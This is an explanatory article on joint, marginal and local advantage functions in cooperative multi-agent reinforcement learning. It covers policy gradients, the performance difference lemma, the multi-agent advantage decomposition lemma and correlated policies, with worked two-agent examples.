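# Joint and Local Advantage Functions in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

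## Cooperative games, value functions and policy gradients

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. At each step, every agent acts, the environment changes, and the team receives a single number as the reward for their combined actions. Researchers apply it to warehouse robots, traffic signals and power grids, and *COSAC* (2026) adds pipelines of large language models and tool-using agents.

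An advantage function measures how much better an action is than the average result of the policy that chose it. A single agent has one such function, but a team has many. The joint advantage measures this for the combined action of all agents, while local advantages measure the contribution of one agent or a few, which researchers have defined in several ways. All of these advantages are differences between value functions of a cooperative game.

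### States, joint actions and values

The usual model is the cooperative Markov game. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six parts:

- the agents, numbered 1 to n;
- the states s in which the environment can be;
- the joint actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one action aᵢ from every agent;
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
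- the reward r(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

A Markov game in general may pay each player differently. The shared reward is what makes this one cooperative.

Agent i has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s), a probability for each of its actions in each state. The agents draw their actions independently once they know the state, so the joint policy is a product:

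π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s)

This limits how agents can coordinate. In a given state, two agents with such policies cannot both go left half the time and both go right the other half, because they will sometimes choose different directions. Each additional agent also multiplies the number of joint actions, so ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions.

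The return is the discounted sum of rewards, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the two value functions are expectations of it. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when everyone follows the current joint policy. The joint action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the team first takes joint action a and only then goes back to the current policy. Each follows from the other:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

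Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Both depend on the policies of all agents. If one agent changes its behaviour, the values change for the others too.

Take a game with one state, one step and two agents, who each choose L or R. The team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays L | 8 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays R | 0 | 4 |

There is no future after the single step, so Q(a) is simply the entry in the table. Suppose each agent plays L with probability 1/2. The four joint actions are then equally likely, and

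V = ¼ · 8 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 4 = 3.

The highest reward the team can get is 8. The agents can get stuck at (R,R), which gives 4, because the reward drops to 0 if only one of them switches.

In most practical problems agents do not see the whole state, so the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes this setting. Each agent receives only its own observation after every joint action, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) depends on its history hᵢ of past actions and observations. V and Q take the joint history h of all agents in place of s. Amato also describes recent work that applies the model to teams of language models, where an agent's prompt is its observation and its complete response is its action. Over a finite horizon, the time to solve an ordinary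 Markov decision process exactly grows polynomially with its size, but the worst case for a Dec-POMDP is essentially doubly exponential. The advantages are defined as before with h in place of s, but whether the learned value function receives h or s matters a good deal for estimation.

### Policy gradients and baselines

Policy gradient methods give each policy adjustable parameters θᵢ, usually the weights of a neural network, and move them in the direction that raises the expected return J. For a one-step game the direction takes little work. Start from J = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) and write ∇ᵢ for the derivative with respect to θᵢ. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, and the logarithm turns the product of policies into a sum in which only agent i's own term contains θᵢ. Hence

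∇ᵢJ = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ).

In a longer game a change of policy also changes which states the team visits. The policy gradient theorem establishes that the formula keeps its shape anyway:

∇ᵢJ = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

Here ρ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the current joint policy. With n = 1, the formula reduces to the single-agent result. In practice, the algorithm estimates the sums by averaging Q(s, a) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) over the states and actions sampled as the team plays. The second factor is the direction that makes aᵢ more likely, and Q scales the step.

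Such averages are noisy, and the standard remedy is a baseline, a quantity b that the algorithm subtracts from Q. It may depend on the state and, in a team, on the actions a₋ᵢ of the other agents, but not on agent i's own action. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient as it was. With s and a₋ᵢ fixed, average over aᵢ:

Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) b(s, a₋ᵢ) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = b(s, a₋ᵢ) Σ ∇ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | s)

= b(s, a₋ᵢ) ∇ᵢ Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = b(s, a₋ᵢ) ∇ᵢ 1 = 0.

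*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same proof for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum. The first line uses independence. Because a₋ᵢ has the same distribution whatever agent i does, b can move outside the sum. A baseline that varied with aᵢ would have to stay inside, and in the extreme case, b = Q(s, a), it would cancel the entire gradient.

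The two-agent game shows the effect in numbers. Let agent 1 play L with probability p, and use p itself as the parameter. At p = 1/2 the factor ∇ log π₁ is 2 when agent 1 plays L and −2 when it plays R. One round of play then gives one of four estimates of the gradient:

| Joint action | Reward | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| (L,R) | 0 | 0 | −6 |
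| (R,L) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (R,R) | 4 | −8 | −2 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 11 | 76 | 40 |

Both columns average to 2, the true derivative, and the baseline nearly halves the variance. V is the most common baseline, and subtracting it from Q gives the joint advantage, Q − V.

If agent 2 plays L with probability q, agent 1's derivative is 12q − 4, which is negative when q is below 1/3. Two agents that both start with a probability of L below 1/3 will climb towards (R,R) and a reward of 4. No baseline can help, because the gradient itself points the wrong way. The convergence results that Amato reports for these methods are therefore only for local optima.

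Collecting new data is slow, so many algorithms take several update steps on the same data, even though the policy changes after the first step. They correct for this by multiplying each old sample by the importance ratio, πᵢ,new(aᵢ | s) / πᵢ,old(aᵢ | s). The old probability cancels, which turns an average under the old policy into an average under the new one. If agent 1 raises its probability of L from 1/2 to 3/4, the ratio is 1.5 for L and 0.5 for R. The reweighted average of the old rewards is then ¼ · (1.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 4) = 3.5, which equals the team's new value when agent 2 still plays each action with probability 1/2. If both agents make that change, the ratio of a joint action is the product of the individual ratios, which is 2.25 for (L,L).

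The ratio corrects for the difference in actions between the two policies but not for the difference in states, which still come from the old policy. Large ratios also let a few samples dominate the average. The new policy should therefore stay close to the old one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method on which several multi-agent algorithms build, discourages larger changes by clipping the ratio to [1 − ε, 1 + ε] for some small ε.

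### Critics and centralised training

The formulas so far contain Q and V, which are not known in advance. The simplest estimate of Q is the return that the team went on to collect. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, and it is complete only when the episode ends. Actor-critic methods instead use a critic, which is a learned estimate of V or Q, and call the policies actors. They typically train the critic on its own predictions, by moving its estimate for the current state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using a critic reduces noise and allows updates during an episode, at the risk of systematic error wherever the critic is wrong.

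Only the actors have to run after training, which makes centralised training with decentralised execution possible. During training, the algorithm may use whatever a simulator can supply, such as the full state, the histories and actions of all agents, and their policies. During execution, each agent acts on its own history alone. A centralised critic fits this scheme well because execution does not require it. Despite its name, it estimates the value of the agents' separate policies, not that of a central controller.

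Amato notes that, under mild assumptions, centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory and often perform similarly in experiments. In practice, centralised critics tend to give more stable values and lower bias but noisier actor updates, so a critic with more information is not automatically better.

Most published comparisons come from a small set of simulators. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives each unit of an army in the video game StarCraft II its own agent with a limited field of view, and the army fights one controlled by the game's scripted AI. SMAX, from *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), is an approximate rebuild of SMAC that runs on graphics processors without the StarCraft engine. Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which first appeared in *FACMAC* (2020), divides the joints of one simulated robot among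 agents that must move it together. MABrax, also part of JaxMARL, recreates five Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks in a faster physics engine.

A respectable win rate on SMAC is weak evidence that agents have learned to respond to one another. According to *SMACv2* (2022), SMAC's 14 scenarios include even fights, fights in which the agents are outnumbered and fights that require a particular trick, but the battles contain little randomness. Rutherford and colleagues point out that on many maps, a policy that receives only the time step and the agent's number can win a non-trivial share of games.

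### One reward, many causes

A shared reward gives the agents a common goal but does not show what each agent's action contributed. Working this out is the credit assignment problem, and *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists an efficient and scalable solution as an open question.

Suppose the team in the two-agent game plays (L,R) and gets 0. Agent 2 could have raised the reward to 8 by playing L, and agent 1 could have raised it to 4 by playing R. Either action is a cause of the failure, and the reward is 0 whichever one is blamed. Similarly, after (L,L) the reward of 8 could be split between the agents as 4 and 4 or as 8 and 0, because there is only one equation for the two unknown shares. *COSAC* calls the problem underdetermined for this reason.

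The same difficulty affects every agent's policy gradient. After (L,R), Q − V is −3 for both agents, so agent 1's update makes L less likely. Yet L is its better action, earning 4 on average against a partner that chooses between L and R with equal probability, while R earns 2. These errors cancel over many rounds, as the mean of 2 in the table confirms, so the estimate is unbiased, but they add variance. Kuba and colleagues trace this variance to an agent's inability to tell whether a better outcome came from its own change of behaviour or from what the others did, and they find that it grows with the number of agents.

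One option is to replace the shared reward with separate local rewards, as *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) does on the grounds that shared rewards scale poorly to many agents. Cooperation then no longer follows from the reward itself, so someone has to design the local rewards to ensure that agents who pursue them still help the team. Local advantages keep the shared reward and obtain each agent's part by comparing values of Q in which different agents' actions are fixed.

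## The joint advantage of a team's combined action

The simplest comparison fixes the actions of all agents at once. The joint advantage of joint action a in state s is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The joint advantage of a team's combined action *a* is the extra discounted return that the team can expect if it takes *a* now and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Most papers call it the advantage function. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the joint advantage function and uses it to score the plans that a language model makes for a team.

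In the two-agent game V is 3, so the joint advantages are the rewards minus 3:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays L | +5 | −3 |
| Agent 1 plays R | −3 | +1 |

The four joint actions are equally likely and their advantages average to zero. This holds for every game and every policy, because V is itself the average of Q:

Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

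Unless all the joint actions the team uses in a state are equally good, some have a positive advantage and others a negative one.

The advantage also depends on the policy. If both agents raise their probability of L to 3/4, V rises to 4.75 and the advantage of (R,R) drops from +1 to −0.75, although the reward for (R,R) is still 4. If only agent 2 raises its probability, V is 3.5 and the advantage of (R,R) is +0.5. In a longer game, Q also changes with the policy. Advantages computed from old data therefore go out of date whenever any agent learns, even for an agent whose own policy has stayed the same.

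### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that relates advantages to the total return. They considered a single agent, but the proof doesn't depend on how the action is structured, so the identity also holds for a team treated as one agent whose action is the combination a of its members' actions. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the identity to joint policies in this way.

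Let π be the old joint policy and π′ a new one. A and V belong to the old policy, and ρ′(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new one. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ ρ′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a).

The new policy's gain is the old policy's joint advantage, averaged over the actions the new policy takes in each state and summed over the states it visits. Kakade and Langford use visit frequencies that add up to 1, so the sum must be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) when returns are not normalised.

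To prove it, first write Q out in full:

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)

Now let the team play the new policy, and add up the discounted advantages along the way. In expectation, step t contributes γᵗ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]. The values cancel in pairs: step 0 contributes +γV(s₁) and step 1 contributes −γV(s₁), and so on down the line. With bounded rewards the last value term shrinks to nothing, which leaves

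E[Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] − E[V(s₀)] = J(π′) − J(π).

The rewards come from the new policy, and V(s₀) is the old policy's return from the same starting state. Grouping the terms on the left side by state gives the lemma.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the lemma by recursion, which may be easier to picture. If the team uses the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on, its gain over using only the old policy is the expected advantage of that one step. The rest of the new policy's gain is the difference between the two policies' values from the next state on, discounted by γ, and the same argument applies to that difference.

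The two-agent game has one state, which the team visits once, so the lemma is easy to check. When both agents raise their probability of L to 3/4, the new policy plays (L,L) with probability 9/16, each of the mixed pairs with probability 3/16 and (R,R) with probability 1/16. The average of the old advantages is

9/16 · 5 + 3/16 · (−3) + 3/16 · (−3) + 1/16 · 1 = 1.75,

and the team's value does rise by 1.75, from 3 to 4.75.

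The lemma is exact for any two joint policies, however different they are. The advantage is a natural target because the team can learn A by playing its old policy, and the new policy is better exactly when it collects a positive total of A. If π′ is an optimal policy, the same formula gives how far the old policy falls short of the optimum. *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the lemma to this gap and then splits it agent by agent. In the game, the best policy always plays (L,L), and the gap is 8 − 3 = 5, which is the advantage of (L,L).

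*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) also uses the lemma to show that the return cannot fall if the new policy's expected advantage, Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a), is at least zero in every state. A team can always meet this condition by taking the joint action with the highest advantage in each state. That advantage is never negative, because the average advantage under the current policy is zero. If no joint action has a positive advantage in any state, no policy can beat the current one.

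Agents that all see the state can carry out such a policy independently because it involves no randomness. But they first have to search over combinations of actions to find the best entry in the joint table.

### When a positive advantage leads to a worse policy

The condition above covers every state. One positive advantage, in one state, promises much less.

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014) discusses a small game, due to Boutilier, that shows why. Agent 1 alone first chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch gives the team a reward of 5 whatever happens next. On the risky branch, each agent chooses a or b, and the team gets 10 if the choices match and −10 if they differ. We leave out discounting because it plays no role here.

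Suppose the old policy always takes the safe branch, but would play (a,a) on the risky one. Entering the risky branch then has an advantage of 10 − 5 = +5. Suppose one update makes agent 1 enter the risky branch and also moves agent 2 from a to b there. This can happen because the old policy never visits that branch, so there is no data to keep agent 2 at a, and changing a neural network's weights can alter its behaviour in states the data does not cover. The new pair of actions has an advantage of −10 − 10 = −20. The lemma gives a change of 5 − 20 = −15, which matches the fall in return from 5 to −10.

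An action with a negative advantage can also be part of a better policy. If both agents would choose at random on the risky branch, its value is 0 and entering it has an advantage of −5. But a new policy that enters it and plays (a,a) gains −5 + 10 = 5. Neither agent can make that gain alone, so Peshkin and colleagues count the safe policy among the game's Nash equilibria, which are policies that no single agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour.

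An algorithm does not know which states the new policy will visit. The usual way out is a surrogate, which replaces ρ′(s) in the lemma by the old policy's visits ρ(s). For the first update in Boutilier's game the surrogate predicts a gain of 5, because the old policy has no visits to the state in which the damage occurs. Schulman and colleagues show that the surrogate has the right value and the right gradient at the old policy, so it is reliable for small enough steps, and they bound the error for larger ones:

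J(π′) ≥ J(π) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, and α is the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any state.

The guarantee is very conservative. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600 εα². The surrogate gain is at most 200 εα, since the discounted visits total 100 and each adds at most 2εα. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only when α is below about 0.005, or half a percent of the probability. Schulman and colleagues use the bound as motivation for their practical algorithm, which limits the average change in the policy instead.

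The constraint is even tighter for a team because α refers to the joint policy. If each of n agents shifts a small share δ of its own probability to different actions, the joint policy can change by almost nδ, and the penalty grows with n².

Even within a single state, policy changes that would each raise the expected reward alone can also lower it when agents make them together. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. Agent 1's mean starts at −0.25 and agent 2's at 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The step limit in the example allows each mean to move by 1. Moving only agent 1's mean to 0.75 raises the expected reward to 0.1875, as does moving only agent 2's mean to −0.75. Moving both lowers it to −0.5625.

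Each agent computed its gain against the other's old policy, whereas the lemma averages the joint advantage over both new policies. Both agents moved in the right direction, and the team would have gained if each had moved by less than 0.5, so the problem was the size of their simultaneous steps.

### One agent's share of the joint advantage

The joint advantage scores a combination of actions, so the −3 after (L,R) counts against agent 1's L even though L is the better action for agent 1.

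Averaging over the teammate's actions corrects this. When agent 1 plays L, the joint advantage is +5 or −3 with equal probability, so L is worth +1 on average. R is worth −1. For any number of agents, the same average is

Aᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) A(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over the teammates' actions a₋ᵢ,

where π₋ᵢ is the joint policy of the teammates. This is agent i's marginal advantage. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls it the "averaged" advantage and justifies treating it like the advantage of a lone agent. As long as the teammates keep their policies, agent i faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over what the teammates do. When a teammate learns, that problem changes.

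The marginal advantage explains why an algorithm can give every agent the same joint advantage and still get the right gradient. V is a valid baseline, so subtracting it from Q in the policy gradient gives

∇ᵢJ = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s),

which is the form that *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) uses, apart from a different scaling of the visits. Only the last factor differs between agents, and it does not depend on what the teammates did. Summing over their actions first turns A into Aᵢ:

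∇ᵢJ = Σₛ ρ(s) Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) Aᵢ(s, aᵢ) ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s), with the inner sum over agent i's own actions

In the game, agent 1's derivative is ½ · 1 · 2 + ½ · (−1) · (−2) = 2, the same value as before.

Peshkin and colleagues prove a closely related result for learning from the raw shared reward. If each agent follows the gradient for its own parameters, the agents together make the same updates as a central learner that adjusts all the parameters at once. The agents need not observe one another's actions, but they must learn at the same time.

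Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, under partial observability, values based on the joint history give the same expected gradient as values based on each agent's own history. They also show that values based only on the current state can bias the gradient, and they find no upper limit on that bias.

In the game, most of the noise in the joint advantage comes from the teammate. When agent 1 plays L, its marginal advantage is 1, but it receives a joint advantage of 5 or −3, depending on its teammate's action. When it plays R, its marginal advantage is −1, and it receives 1 or −3. The joint advantage has a variance of 11, of which 1 comes from agent 1's choice and 10 from agent 2's. Kuba and colleagues derive an upper limit, proportional to the number of teammates, on the extra variance of the gradient estimate.

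A correct gradient can still lead away from the best joint action, as it does when both agents start with a probability of L below 1/3. At a probability of 0.1, (L,L) has the largest advantage in the table, +4.68, but the marginal advantage of L is −2.52 because the partner also chooses L only one time in ten. Averaging over the partner's actions removes the information that (L,L) is best. Lyu and colleagues conclude that, in general, a centralised critic cannot by itself fix the coordination failures of decentralised learners, since the expected gradient is the same with either kind of critic.

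### The size of the joint table

A full table of joint advantages has one entry for every joint action in every state, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, train a simulated humanoid whose body is split among 17 agents. Even if each agent had only three actions, a single state would need about 129 million entries. A neural network with a separate output for each joint action has the same problem, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, call that design impractical to train.

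For each sample, the policy gradient needs only the advantage of the joint action that the team took. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, estimates this advantage from the observed rewards and a learned value function V. Other uses also need the advantages of joint actions that the team did not take. An algorithm has to compare joint actions to find the best one, and it has to average over all the actions the teammates might have taken to compute a marginal advantage exactly.

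## Advantages of subsets of agents and how they add up

The joint advantage fixes every agent's action, and the marginal advantage fixes one agent's action and averages over the rest. A single definition covers both cases and any other group of agents in the team, and it leads to a simple rule for splitting the joint advantage into one term per agent.

### Fixing the actions of some agents

Let x be the actions of some of the agents and y the actions of everyone else. The subset action-value is the joint action-value averaged over y:

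Q(s, x) = Σ π(y | s) Q(s, x, y), summed over all y

The action value of a subset of agents is the return the team can expect if those agents take actions x in state s, their teammates follow their current policies, and everyone follows the current policy from the next step on. If the subset is empty, this value is an average over all joint actions and equals V(s). If the subset includes every agent, there are no teammates' actions to average over, and the value equals Q(s, a).

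In the two-agent game, agent 1 alone has a subset action-value of ½ · 8 + ½ · 0 = 4 for L and ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 for R. Agent 2 has the same values because the reward table is symmetric.

Now let z be the actions of one or more agents outside the subset. The local advantage of z given x is

A(s, z | x) = Q(s, x, z) − Q(s, x).

This advantage measures how much the expected return changes when the agents outside the subset choose z, given that x is already fixed. Kuba and colleagues published both definitions in 2021 in their work on gradient variance and used them later that year as the basis for their trust-region method.

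If x is empty and z contains everyone's action, the local advantage is the joint advantage. If x is empty and z is one agent's action, it is that agent's marginal advantage. If x contains the actions of all of agent i's teammates, it is agent i's counterfactual advantage. Many authors use the name "local advantage" only for this last case. For agent 1 in the two-agent game, the values are:

| | Agent 2's action not fixed | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays R |
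|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays L | 4 − 3 = +1 | 8 − 4 = +4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Agent 1 plays R | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 4 − 2 = +2 |

Each column averages to zero under agent 1's policy. The same is true in any game, because Q(s, x) is the average of Q(s, x, z) over z.

### The decomposition lemma

Put the agents in any order and number them accordingly. The multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma states that, for every state and joint action,

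A(s, a) = A(s, a₁) + A(s, a₂ | a₁) + … + A(s, aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each term is a sequential local advantage, the advantage of one agent's action given the actions of the agents before it. To prove the lemma, write every term as a difference of two values:

[Q(s, a₁) − V(s)] + [Q(s, a₁, a₂) − Q(s, a₁)] + … + [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

Every value between the two ends appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave the joint advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The performance difference lemma uses the same kind of cancellation, but over time steps rather than over agents within one step.

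The sum can also start after some actions are fixed and stop before the last agent. For example, with three agents, A(s, (a₂, a₃) | a₁) = A(s, a₂ | a₁) + A(s, a₃ | a₁, a₂). Kuba and colleagues prove this general version and use it for their results on variance.

Unlike value-decomposition methods, the proof makes no assumption about the form of Q. VDN writes the joint action-value as a sum of one value per agent, and QMIX combines per-agent values in a more flexible but still restricted way. The lemma holds in the two-agent game even though no VDN-style sum can reproduce that game's rewards. Such a sum would require the rewards for (L,L) and (R,R) to have the same total as the rewards for (L,R) and (R,L), but the totals are 12 and 0.

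The proof also works without a shared reward. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the same cancellation to games in which each agent has its own value function, and then to the advantage for a fairness objective.

### How the terms depend on the order

Take the joint action (R,R), which has a joint advantage of +1. If agent 1 comes first, its R lowers the expected reward from 3 to 2, so its term is −1. Agent 2's R then raises the expected reward from 2 to 4, so its term is +2. If agent 2 comes first, agent 2 gets −1 and agent 1 gets +2. The sum is +1 both times, but the agents have swapped shares. The other joint actions behave in a similar way:

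| Joint action | Terms if agent 1 comes first | Terms if agent 2 comes first | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (L,L) | agent 1: +1, agent 2: +4 | agent 1: +4, agent 2: +1 | +5 |
| (L,R) | agent 1: +1, agent 2: −4 | agent 1: −2, agent 2: −1 | −3 |
| (R,L) | agent 1: −1, agent 2: −2 | agent 1: −4, agent 2: +1 | −3 |
| (R,R) | agent 1: −1, agent 2: +2 | agent 1: +2, agent 2: −1 | +1 |

Even the sign of an agent's share can depend on the order of the agents. When the agents play (L,R), agent 1's L counts as +1 in one order and −2 in the other. The lemma therefore gives an exact total but no unique division of credit. Averaging over all orders would remove the arbitrary choice, but it defines credit differently.

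Each agent's share of the joint advantage is the same in every order only if Q is a sum of per-agent parts. In that case, the teammates' actions add the same amount to both values in the difference, and that amount cancels out. Otherwise, an agent's share depends on which teammates come before it, but not on their order. With n agents, each agent has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of predecessors, so in a team of 17 it can have up to 65,536 different shares of a single joint action's advantage.

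To compute its term in the sum, an agent needs the actions of the agents before it and the policies of the agents after it, in addition to its own action. The other agents' actions and policies are available during centralised training but not during execution.

### Choosing actions one agent at a time

The lemma suggests a way to search for a good joint action. Kuba and colleagues let the agents choose in order. Agent 1 picks an action with a positive marginal advantage, agent 2 picks one with a positive local advantage given agent 1's choice, and so on. The joint advantage is the sum of these advantages, so it is also positive. If an agent has no such action, it can pick one with an advantage of zero, because its local advantages average to zero under its policy.

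Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* that the number of candidates in this search is the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, whereas a search over joint actions has to cover their product. For 17 agents with three actions each, that is 51 candidates instead of about 129 million. But each candidate's score is an average over the remaining agents' possible actions, so the search takes little computation only if a learned critic can supply the subset action-values.

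Zhang and colleagues also use this rule to score their language model's plans. The model proposes an action for one robot at a time, and a critic estimates the local advantage of that action given the actions already in the plan. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model has to propose another action.

The search finds a joint action with a positive advantage, but not necessarily the best one. In the earlier case where both agents play L with probability 0.1, agent 1's best choice is R, with an advantage of +0.28, and agent 2's best reply is also R, with +0.40. The search ends at (R,R) with a joint advantage of +0.68, although (L,L) has +4.68. If agent 1 had picked L, agent 2's best reply would have been L, but agent 1's marginal advantage does not reflect that reply. Wen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they equate maximising each agent's own local advantage with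 maximising the joint advantage.

The same problem affects a formula that Zhang and colleagues derive from the lemma. They start from a joint policy that multiplies the old probability of each joint action by exp(A/β), where a smaller β favours good actions more strongly, and then split it into one policy per agent. The exponential of a sum factorises, but each agent's probabilities must also add up to 1, and the constant that ensures this depends on the actions of its predecessors, so the product of the separate policies differs from the joint policy. In the two-agent game with β = 1 and all actions initially equally likely, (L,L) has probability 0.98 under the joint policy and 0.88 under the product of the separate policies.

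A joint action's advantage can also be positive when some of its terms are negative, as with (R,R). An algorithm that accepts only positive terms would reject agent 1's R and never reach agent 2's +2.

### Policies whose actions are correlated

So far the agents have drawn their actions independently, which limits how they can coordinate. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this limit with the chain rule of probability, which can express any distribution over joint actions if agents see one another's choices:

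π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Wen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) has this form. Its network generates the agents' actions one after another, much as a language model generates words, and each action can depend on all earlier ones.

With such a policy, the original definition of the subset action-value no longer works. Let agent 1 play L or R with equal probability, and let agent 2 copy it. The team gets 8 half the time and 4 half the time, so V is 6 and (R,R) has a joint advantage of −2. Each agent still plays L half the time, so if the averages treat the agents as independent, the value for the empty subset is still 3, not 6. The terms for (R,R) are still −1 and +2, which add up to +1 instead of −2.

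The solution is to average over what the teammates do given that the subset takes actions x:

Q(s, x) = Σ π(y | s, x) Q(s, x, y), summed over all y

Wen and colleagues define the subset action-value as the expected return conditional on the fixed actions. For independent agents, π(y | s, x) equals π(y | s), so the two definitions agree. With the conditional definition, the empty subset gives V for any joint policy, the intermediate values cancel as before, and the lemma holds. In the example, agent 1's term for (R,R) is 4 − 6 = −2 and agent 2's is 4 − 4 = 0.

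However, a local advantage means something different when agents are correlated, because it also includes the change in what the remaining teammates are likely to do. With independent agents, their behaviour stays the same when actions are compared. Including the change makes sense for agent 1, whose choice leads agent 2 to copy it. But if agent 2 comes first in the sum, its R gets an advantage of −2 and agent 1's R gets 0, even though agent 2 only copied agent 1.

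An action can get credit without affecting the reward. Suppose the reward depends on agent 1 alone, with 8 for L and 0 for R, and agent 2 still copies agent 1. If agent 2's term comes first in the sum, its L has a local advantage of +4, only because it indicates that agent 1 played L. Each term can be read as the effect of an agent's choice only if the terms are added in the order in which the agents choose.

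The chain rule holds for any ordering of the agents, so the order in which they choose does not limit what a sufficiently flexible policy can represent, but it can still affect training. *PMAT* (2025) adds a learned order to MAT and reports faster learning and better results than several strong baselines. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) has its network predict which agent should act next. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) object in *Bridging MARL to SARL* that such methods have to search among n! possible orders. They attribute the sensitivity to order partly to MAT training every agent on the whole joint advantage instead of that agent's own term.

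Their example is another one-step game, in which two agents each choose A or B and agent 1 chooses first. The team gets 1 for (A,A), 100 for (B,B), 0 if only agent 2 plays B, and −100 if only agent 1 does. When agent 1 plays B and agent 2 answers with A, the large negative advantage makes both choices less likely. Agent 1 may then stop trying B before agent 2 learns to answer it with B.

The lemma would instead assign almost all of the blame to agent 2. If both agents start by choosing at random, V is 0.25 and agent 1's B has an expected reward of 0, so agent 1's term is only −0.25, while agent 2's is −100. The joint advantage of B, averaged over agent 2's replies, is also −0.25. Training agent 1 on the joint advantage therefore adds noise but no systematic error, though noise on this scale can still end exploration.

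Zhao and colleagues also point out that the theory for sequential updates guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. In one such equilibrium of their game, agent 1 always plays A, and agent 2 plays A whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 cannot gain by switching to B, which would yield −100, and agent 2 cannot gain by changing how it responds to B, because agent 1 never plays B.

*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a stronger result under stronger assumptions. Policy gradients converge to an optimal joint policy if every agent's policy depends on the actions of all its predecessors and, among other conditions, every combination of state and predecessors' actions continues to occur. The last condition rules out the bad equilibrium. As long as agent 1 sometimes plays B, agent 2 gains by answering with B, and once agent 2 does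 so reliably, B is worth 100 to agent 1.

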